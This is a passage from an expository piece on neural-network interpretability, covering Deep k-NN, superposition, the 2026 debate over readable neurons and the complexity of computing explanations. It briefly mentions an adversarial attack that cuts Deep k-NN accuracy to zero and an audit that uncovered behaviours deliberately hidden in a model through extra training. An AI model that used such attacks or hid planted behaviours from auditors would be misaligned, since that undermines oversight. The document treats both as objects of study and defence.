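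One response is to measure distance between a neural network's learned representations of the images instead. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, did this at every layer of a trained network. They ran all the training images through the network and stored each layer's output. For a new image, their method finds the 75 training images with the closest representations at each layer, measured by the angle between representations. For each possible label, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different label.

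Suppose a network has three layers, so that a new image has 225 neighbours, and 215 of them are 7s. The other 10 neighbours count against the label 7. The method compares this number with the counts for a separate set of images whose labels are known. If 60% of those images had at least 10 neighbours with a different label from their own, the label 7 gets a score of 60%. The method predicts the label with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's *credibility*.

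This hardly changed the network's accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. The larger benefit was a warning when no past cases supported an answer. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit model images of letters, the network's own probability for its answer averaged 33%, while the credibility averaged 6%.

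The neighbours are less clear as reasons. A well-known image network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", which an earlier study had treated as a sign of bias about skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training images labelled "basketball" whose representations in the last hidden layer were closest to the photograph's. Seven showed black players and three white players. Many also showed a ball of similar colour in the air, and players with white clothes and similar arm positions.

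Any of these features could have made the images similar to the network, and the neighbours alone don't show which did. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the photograph, the network's answer changed to "racket" and the neighbours were all white tennis players on green backgrounds. They concluded that the ball, as well as skin colour, had contributed to the first answer. They searched only among images with the predicted label, so the neighbours also could not show whether images of some other sport were closer.

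In the loan example, Q can ask how the bank measured similarity and get a formula about income and debt. The formula in Deep k-NN instead compares the outputs of neurons. The early layers of these networks have tens of thousands of neurons, and nobody has named what they respond to. Rosenfeld and Richardson discuss a similar case, in which a network gives two pictures a similarity score that most people cannot understand. They suggest that showing someone both pictures can serve as an explanation, because the person can judge the similarity directly. That may justify the score, but the person may see a resemblance that the network did not use.

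Small changes to an image can also change its neighbours. *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin, 2019) describes an attack that reduced the method's accuracy from 98.8% to zero by slightly altering images of digits. Because Deep k-NN predicts from the labels of an image's neighbours, the attack must have replaced many of the neighbours that supported the right answer.

Some recent work replaces the nearest cases with examples that are easier to understand. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) selects images that are typical of the predicted label, and tries this on digits in Kannada, an Indian script that many users cannot read. When the model misclassifies a digit, the user can compare it with a clearer picture of the predicted digit. However, these images are no longer the cases that the model found most similar.

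## Why the inside of a neural network is hard to read

Deep k-NN can show people which images a network treats as similar, but it measures similarity using the outputs of neurons that nobody has matched to a concept. Even a network small enough to work through by hand has this problem.

### Two hidden neurons

The first loan network went straight from the inputs to the answer. Suppose the bank now trains a network with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and training settles on these weights:

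h₁ = max(0, 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 0.1 × income + 0.1 × debt − 7)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The function max(0, …) replaces a negative total with zero. The network predicts repayment if the score is positive.

| Borrower | Income | Debt | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 2 | repayment |
| B | 60 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1 | repayment |
| C | 45 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | repayment |
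| D | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −1 | default |
| E | 55 | 45 | 0 | 3 | −4 | default |
| F | 25 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | default |
| Q | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | default |

The network classifies all six past loans correctly. It predicts that Q will default, although the decision tree and the vote of three neighbours both predict repayment.

Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the meaning of h₁ and h₂ is harder to state, because training only adjusted nine numbers until the errors went away. h₁ could be read as a measure of financial comfort, since it rises above zero when income exceeds debt by more than 10. h₂ rises above zero when income and debt add up to more than 70, a sum lenders have no obvious use for. h₂ is above zero for both B, who repaid, and E, who did not.

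The size of a neuron's output means little by itself either. If training had doubled every number inside h₁ and halved h₁'s weight in the score, all the predictions would be the same, but h₁ would be 6 instead of 3 for borrower A.

With some algebra, a patient reader can still find out what this network does. When both neurons are active, the score is

(0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 1) − (0.1 × income + 0.1 × debt − 7) − 1 = 5 − 0.2 × debt

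Income cancels out, so the score is positive if debt is below 25. When only h₁ is active, the score is 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debt − 2, which is positive if income exceeds debt by more than 20. When h₁ is zero, the score is −1 or lower. The network is therefore equivalent to a simple rule that predicts repayment exactly when income exceeds debt by more than 20 and debt is below 25. Q's debt of 24 is just low enough, but Q's income exceeds it by only 16.

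That reason is faithful, and as clear as any from the decision tree. But neither 20 nor 25 is among the network's nine numbers, and neither condition corresponds to a single neuron. The reader had to consider each combination of active and inactive neurons. Two neurons have only four combinations, but thirty neurons with at least thirty inputs can have more than a billion.

### Distributed representations

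The limit on debt comes from the two neurons together. h₁ contains income minus debt, h₂ contains income plus debt, and when the network subtracts one from the other, only debt remains. Researchers call this a *distributed representation*, in which the network represents a property as a pattern across several neurons and each neuron helps to represent several properties. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, credit Smolensky (1986) with observing that a network's high-level concepts need not correspond to individual neurons.

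A distributed representation need not lose information. When h₁ and h₂ are both active, someone who knows the right combination of them can recover an applicant's debt exactly. But a network does not come with a list of the right combinations, and a layer with thousands of neurons has infinitely many possible ones.

Individual neurons can then be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a major limitation of the first big project to reverse-engineer a network, an image-recognition model called InceptionV1. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a later neuron gives this one a large positive weight, a researcher cannot tell from the weight alone whether the later neuron detects cats or cars.

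### Three features in two dimensions

The loan network has two neurons and only two quantities to represent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks with more features (properties that a network represents internally) than they had room to represent separately. Such a network can use *superposition*, representing the features as overlapping directions.

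Suppose part of an image model has only two numbers in which to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a tree. It can give each of them a direction, at 120 degrees to the other two:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The model records a picture by adding up the directions of the features in it. A neuron later checks for a feature by multiplying each of the two recorded numbers by that feature's corresponding number, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

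A picture of a cat gives (1, 0). The check for a cat returns 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The check for a car returns 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the check for a tree also returns −0.5. These two negative totals are *interference*, a side effect of the overlap between directions. The neuron turns negative totals into zeros, so the final answers are 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly right.

| Picture contains | Check for cat | Check for car | Check for tree |
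|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat, car and tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, each halves the other's strength through interference. When all three are present, their directions cancel out and the model records (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture.

This scheme works well only when the features are rare. If each appears independently in 5% of pictures, then about 95% of the pictures that contain any of them contain only one, and all three appear together in about one picture in 8,000. The model can then represent a third feature with little loss. If each appeared independently in half of all pictures, one picture in eight would contain all three, and the scheme would often fail.

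The two recorded numbers are also hard to read. A value of −0.5 in the first position could mean a car or a tree. In the second position, a positive value means a car, a negative value means a tree, and zero could mean a cat, nothing, or everything at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very simple networks and found that the networks adopted arrangements like this one without anyone designing them. The features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and the networks went into superposition abruptly as conditions changed. The researchers also showed that networks can do at least some computation on features stored this way, but cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. Larger networks would have much more to gain from superposition, because the number of available directions grows exponentially with the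 number of dimensions if a network can tolerate a fixed small amount of overlap.

Polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses "superposition" only for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions. In the loan network, h₁ and h₂ both mix income with debt, but the network has two neurons for these two quantities, so their representations don't have to overlap.

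The distinction matters because superposition would make individual neurons nearly useless as evidence. If a network combines features only because they rarely occur together, knowing that a neuron responds to cats doesn't help us guess what else it responds to. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that represent the activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

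### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence for superposition, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay published by the AI company Goodfire. He argued that he and others had misread their best-known examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If he is right, a plain V with no cat or car in the picture should also activate the neuron.

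The other example was a circuit (a group of connected neurons) that Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve, as the checks for cat, car and tree do in the example above. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it. He also says that this was the only such circuit they showed and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

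He also blames the design of InceptionV1 for much of the confusion. In the 2010s he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since trained versions with standard architectural improvements from later years, keeping the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of their last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack in more unrelated features. But when Cammarata trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

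In his account, the seemingly arbitrary packing is mostly "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up new meanings during training that branch off from its earlier ones. In a language model, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

Even with Cammarata's account, this neuron remains polysemantic in that someone who sees it active still has to find out whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself". But the account makes the neuron easier to investigate, because a researcher can follow the connections from one meaning to the next. That would be impossible if the network had combined the meanings at random.

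Some earlier evidence fits his account less well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found features that were not apparent from individual neurons, including detectors for curves at angles that the known detectors did not cover. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts, which might only be the side branches that Cammarata describes. The additional curve detectors are harder to reconcile with his account, because they suggest that a list of neurons leaves out some of what the network represents.

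Explaining a neuron after seeing what activates it is also risky, because almost any two things have something in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods for interpreting networks, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

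### Testing the neurons of language models

Most of the argument since October has been about language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They process each token through attention layers, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons. In many recent models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two directions may have different meanings. Researchers call these directions the neuron's two *poles*.

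Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Three years earlier, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, so the rise does not show that networks themselves became that much easier to interpret.

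Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It could have several jobs if the weak responses count, but only one if they don't. He thinks the exact percentage matters less than why things share a neuron.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, replaced this kind of judgement with experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a paper from Goodfire. They used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them.

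They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. Weak activations most often make a neuron appear to do unrelated jobs, so if the model barely needs them, researchers have a reason to ignore them.

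Next they traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest, but some were still polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using these descriptions, another AI model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a stronger test than asking whether the descriptions sound right. But random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most other writing.

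In a harder test, the judge model had to predict a neuron's output for each token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the language model worse, and then substituted the predicted outputs. Where the neuron was strongly active, this restored 73% of the performance recoverable by their procedure. The descriptions also let the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results make it unlikely that the descriptions are spurious, at least for strong activations. But a short description still leaves out some of what a neuron does, as the remaining 27% shows.

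### What neurons add to the output

A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated inputs may have a consistent effect on the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automatically generated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention John.

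In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, study effects like this using the way these models pass information between layers. Every token has a running list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. They explain that a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its current activation. A researcher can therefore work out which words that fixed list makes more likely, rather than guessing from the inputs alone.

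They used this to examine three common objections to studying neurons. The most familiar is that one neuron responds to many unrelated inputs. A neuron added two unrelated concepts to the stream at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrower than Cammarata's 90%, because it covers only the neuron's effect on one occasion, not everything that can activate it.

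Another objection is that layers may represent the same concept differently, so a researcher would have to learn a new code for each layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

The experiments partly confirmed the remaining objection, that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still recognise what each contributes. The debt limit in the loan network, by contrast, is spread among parts that have no such meaning.

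Two other lines of work support the use of neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about as few neurons in MLP layers are needed to account for a behaviour as features of sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons were better than keyword or similarity searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

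### How many neurons a model needs at once

The 2.9% result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep active per token to stay within that limit.

Larger models needed more neurons, although the share they needed fell, which seems to favour Goodfire. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons (37.9% of its total), while the largest, which has about 36 times as many neurons, needed about 286,000 (21.5%). The same thing happened in all four families of *dense* models, which use all of their neurons on every token.

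| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when one counts all of its active neurons. Tigges and colleagues did not apply their method to a shared expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If one ranks all the active neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough.

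The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent specialisation. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will look specialised because they never receive anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard grouping method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as specialised as before. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

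A neuron can still have a short, accurate description, but such descriptions are of limited help to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer. Even if all 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token had perfect descriptions, reading them at ten seconds each would take 33 days without a break, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens. The model would still be far from meeting Lipton's test of simulatability, which is whether a person can follow the whole calculation in a reasonable time.

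Explaining one part of an answer may take less work than the total suggests. The total covers the neurons that keep the model's predictions good in general, including its grammar and spelling, and a person asking about one part may need only a small fraction of them. Methods that trace a network's computation are meant to find that fraction.

### Readable neurons and an understood network

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from enthusiasm to dismissal. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public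 an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports.

Prediction tests in a later paper by Tigges and colleagues give Potts's hunch some support. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because his is for the whole computation and Cammarata's is for single neurons.

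The loan network shows that someone can understand every neuron without knowing how the network behaves. Both of its neurons have exact one-line descriptions: "income exceeds debt by more than 10" and "income and debt add up to more than 70". The network would therefore score 100% on Cammarata's measure. Yet a loan officer who had memorised both descriptions would still have to work out how the neurons combine to learn that the network refuses everyone with a debt of 25 or more. Cammarata says that his findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

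The connections between neurons may also be harder to read than the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained language model working near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. Finally, a method that splits a model's weights into components found fewer components in use than there were neurons, so there was no obvious need for one neuron to serve several components.

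If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while the information that passes between them is still mixed together. In the cat, car and tree example, suppose one neuron writes "car" to a stream with only two numbers, and a later neuron reads "tree" from it. The overlap between the two directions gives the neurons a connection of −0.5. The network seems to have learned that cars are evidence against trees, but the connection is negative only because two numbers are too few to keep the three directions from overlapping.

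In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections *interference weights* and define them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components that are never active together on real text can still have a strong connection between them, so a researcher who reads the weights as a wiring diagram will find circuits that do nothing. In an earlier toy model, Turner and colleagues could tell many of the useful connections from the others by how much each affected the loss. They have now trained a language model on real text to see whether they can make the same distinction there, but it has only one layer, whereas models in everyday use have dozens.

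Another worry is that all these measurements were made on ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want to interpret models largely because the models may do something unexpected and harmful in a new situation, so researchers' choice of prompts matters a great deal. A 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so it could reflect slightly worse predictions everywhere, or almost no change on most text and serious damage in a few rare cases. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues silenced might matter most in those rare cases.

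Shone and Dunlap provide some evidence that comparing each neuron in a model before and after extra training can reveal unexpected behaviour. The differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden in the model. But researchers had planted those behaviours on purpose, and the method needs a copy of the model from before the extra training.

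## How hard it is to compute a correct explanation for each kind of model

Someone who cannot follow a network's neurons could still use a computer to search for exact answers to particular questions about its decisions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing kinds of model by how much computation such questions require. They wanted to find out whether the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks holds under a formal definition.

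### Three questions for any model

Their models take yes-or-no inputs. The loan tree fits this format if its inputs are "Is income above 37.5?" and "Is debt at most 32.5?". For Q, with an income of 40 and a debt of 24, both answers are yes, the only combination for which the tree predicts repayment.

Formally, a counterfactual explanation is the *smallest change* to the inputs that would flip the answer. Changing either input alone could get Q refused, so the smallest change by number of inputs changed is one. Measured in money, it is a fall in income of 2.5, since debt would have to rise by more than 8.5.

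Another question is which *smallest sufficient reason* supports the answer. If f(x) is the model's answer to case x, a set of inputs S is a sufficient reason for that answer when f(z) = f(x) for every case z that matches x on all the inputs in S. Q's income is not sufficient by itself, because a high debt would still lead to refusal. Q's debt is not sufficient by itself either, so the smallest sufficient reason for Q contains both inputs, whereas borrower E's contains only debt.

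The last question is what *share of completions* of a partial input gives a particular answer. A partial input fixes some values and leaves others open, and a completion is one way of filling in the open values. If the bank knows only that an applicant's income is above 37.5, one of the two completions leads to repayment, so the share is 50%.

### Grades of difficulty

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the problem:

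- **P**: a program can always find the answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size.
- **NP**: a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but finding one may take very long.
- **coNP**: a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but finding one may take very long.
- **Σ₂ᵖ**, the next level up: even checking one proposed solution may require a long search for counterexamples.
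- **#P**: the task is to count all the solutions to a problem in NP.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve the complete problems of the last four classes quickly in every case. The 2020 results depend on this belief.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Single-layer perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
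|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. A single-layer perceptron, like the first loan network, has no hidden layers. Multilayer networks are harder than decision diagrams on every question, as commonly believed. They are also harder than perceptrons on every question except counting, and even there a program can quickly approximate the count for a perceptron but not for a multilayer network. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are easier overall.

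### Why networks are harder

In a tree, a program can find the smallest change in one pass from the leaves upwards. It gives each leaf a score of 0 if the leaf's answer differs from the current one, and infinity if it does not. Each question then gets the lower of its branches' scores, after 1 is added to any branch that requires changing an input. In Q's case, the debt question and the income question above it both score 1, so one change is enough. With a perceptron, the program ranks the inputs by how strongly they support the current answer and changes the strongest first.

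No such shortcut works for every network with hidden layers, because a network can contain a difficult puzzle. Suppose a museum wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. In a simplified version of the proof by Barceló and colleagues, each input is 1 if a junction has a guard and 0 if it does not. For a corridor between junctions a and b, the network has a hidden neuron

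h = max(0, 1 − a − b)

which is 1 if the corridor is unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these neurons and answers yes if the total is 0.

With no guards, the answer is no. The smallest change that turns it into yes is the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor. A program that could quickly find the smallest change for any network could therefore quickly solve the museum's problem and every other problem in NP.

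Each neuron in this network is easy to interpret, since it means that a certain corridor is unguarded. Computing a correct explanation is still hard because the inputs can be combined in so many ways.

The smallest sufficient reason is harder still to find, because even checking one candidate means searching for a completion that changes the answer. Explanations can also be harder to compute for deeper networks. Barceló and colleagues showed that, if a standard conjecture about a finer scale of difficulty is true, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6 in networks whose weights have limited precision.

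Explaining a tree is fast only relative to the tree's size, and a tree can be much larger than a network that gives the same answers. If the museum has 30 corridors that share no junctions, the network needs only 30 hidden neurons. An equivalent tree needs more than a billion leaves, because each of the 2³⁰ ways to post exactly one guard per corridor leads to a different leaf, so even a single pass through the whole tree would take a long time.

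### Hard questions about readable models

The table also shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-complete. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) confirms that removing conditions from a path one at a time is fast, but this only guarantees a reason from which nothing more can be removed, and a different reason might be shorter.

A bank might accept a less strict reason, one that gives the same answer for, say, 90% of the ways to fill in the other inputs, but such reasons are harder to compute. Borrower E was refused for high debt despite a high income. With nothing fixed, three of the four possible combinations (75%) lead to refusal. Fixing E's high income lowers the share to 50%, and fixing the debt as well raises it to 100%. Because adding an input can make a reason worse, a trimming program can no longer safely stop when every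 single removal fails. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that finding even an irreducible reason of this kind is hard for trees in general, though not for some restricted types of tree. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that even approximating the size of the shortest reason is hard for trees.

Explanations are harder to compute for rule lists and rule sets than for trees. Ordyniak and colleagues found that even an irreducible sufficient reason is hard to compute for them, including when every rule is short. For example, the museum network is equivalent to a rule set with one rule per corridor: "if neither end has a guard, answer no". These rules are easy to read, but finding the smallest change that triggers none of them is still the vertex cover problem. Each path to a leaf in a tree describes a group of cases that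 all get the same answer, whereas with a rule set a program may have to search for a case that triggers none of the rules.

Ordyniak and colleagues also looked for conditions that make these problems manageable. If a rule list has few rules, a program can efficiently find every kind of explanation they studied, however many inputs there are. For a single tree, a program can feasibly search for a sufficient reason of at most two or three inputs by trying every small combination. For a large forest of trees that vote, finding sufficient reasons stays hard even if the explanations are short or every tree has a fixed small size.

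### Nearest neighbours and the choice of distance

A nearest-neighbour model bases each prediction on similar past cases, which can serve as its explanation. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases may be of little use when each has hundreds of inputs, and they study which inputs matter instead. They found that the difficulty of computing this kind of explanation depends on the distance measure and on k, the number of neighbours used, which they assume is odd and fixed in advance.

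| Distance | Find the smallest change | Check a sufficient reason | Find the smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | P | P | NP-complete |
| Sum of the differences | NP-complete | P if k = 1; coNP-complete if k ≥ 3 | NP-complete if k = 1; NP-hard if k ≥ 3 |
| Number of yes-or-no inputs that differ | NP-complete | P if k = 1; coNP-complete if k ≥ 3 | NP-complete if k = 1; Σ₂ᵖ-complete if k ≥ 3 |

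Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored cases form a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two inputs. The cases that get a particular answer therefore fill flat-sided regions, and standard methods can find the nearest point in each. In the loan example with k = 3, Q's answer changes when F becomes closer than C. The nearest point where this happens has income about 0.83 lower and debt about 0.21 higher than Q, a much smaller change than the tree requires.

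The number of regions grows quickly with k. If a bank has 500 repaid and 500 defaulted loans, the method may have to examine 500 regions for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. Barceló and colleagues give evidence that no method for finding the smallest change can avoid this kind of growth.

If distance is the sum of the differences, the boundary between two stored cases has bends, and finding the smallest change that flips the answer is NP-complete even with k = 1 and only those two cases. The task resembles the knapsack problem, a well-known hard problem in which one chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each input is an item, its weight is how far it must move, and its value is how much the move helps to flip the answer.

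Checking a sufficient reason stays easy for k = 1. The program takes each stored case with the opposite outcome and copies its values into all the inputs that are free to change. If none of these copies flips the answer, no other change to the free inputs will. With k = 3, the changed case must be close to two opposite-outcome cases at once to flip the answer, and copying values from one of them may not be the best way to get close to both.

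Barceló and colleagues could still compute explanations in practice, even for NP-hard questions. Using general-purpose solvers on a laptop, they explained models with k = 1, hundreds of inputs and thousands of stored cases in under two minutes. In one example, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten 4 made the model classify it as a 9.

### One answer or every answer

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found that whether explaining a whole model is harder than explaining one of its answers depends on the kind of model. They define a *global* sufficient reason as a set of inputs that determines the model's answer in every possible case, so the remaining inputs never matter. If the bank also recorded applicants' shoe sizes but the loan tree ignored them, the tree's smallest global sufficient reason would be income and debt.

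For trees, finding the smallest global sufficient reason is in P, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single answer is NP-complete. The global task is also easier for networks. A model has only one irreducible global reason, so removing unneeded features always leads to the smallest one, whereas a single answer can have exponentially many irreducible reasons.

The opposite is true of linear models. Suppose a model has three yes-or-no inputs worth 10, 10 and 1 points, and accepts anyone who scores at least 10. The last input never matters, because the other two can only add up to 0, 10 or 20. With many inputs, a program may have to search a vast number of combinations to find out whether an input with a small weight could ever change the decision.

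A global sufficient reason is much less informative than a description of the model. "Income and debt", for example, leaves out both thresholds. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) add that such a set often includes nearly every input, since it must include any input that matters in even one case. They studied a looser version that averages the share of unchanged answers over many cases. In the loan tree with yes-or-no inputs, fixing income lowers E's share from 75% to 50% but raises the average over all four combinations from 62.5% to 75%. Because adding inputs never lowers this average, trimming again produces an irreducible set. A program can do this quickly even for a neural network if it averages over a fixed collection of recorded cases. The guarantee then applies only to that collection, and the same task for a single answer remains NP-hard.

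Restricting explanations to realistic cases can make them harder to compute. A sufficient reason normally has to hold for every combination of inputs, including absurd ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a small tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels might determine the tree's answer for every real digit, but not when the other pixels show part of a cat. Excluding such images requires a second model that recognises realistic ones. If that model is a neural network, finding an irreducible reason for the tree's answer becomes NP-hard.

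### Computing time and human understanding

A hardness result describes the worst case, in which any method will be slow for some models of a given kind as they grow. Particular models may still be easy to explain. A few lines of algebra were enough to explain the loan network with two hidden neurons. Barceló and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their focus on the worst case was a limitation and that their rankings depend on the questions they chose.

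They also did not claim to have measured human understanding. A program can instantly find the smallest change for a linear model with 10,000 anonymous inputs, but the result may be a list of 300 inputs that mean nothing to anyone. Conversely, the museum network counts as hard because it is hard to compute the smallest change that would fix a refused plan. Yet a guard could explain any refusal by pointing to one unguarded corridor, which is a sufficient reason with only two inputs.

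Unless the common beliefs about P and NP are wrong, these results rule out a tool that quickly gives exact answers to these questions for every large network. Developers have to approximate, give up some guarantees or accept that the tool will sometimes fail to finish. Exact Shapley values, a popular way of scoring inputs, are similarly hard to compute because they involve a form of counting.

In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) proposed *decision complexity*, a measure closer to the work a person would do. It is the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction for a new case. They count the questions and leaves of a tree, the inputs of a linear model (plus any constant term), the stored cases of a nearest-neighbour model and the connections of a neural network. They present this as a partial measure of what Lipton called simulatability.

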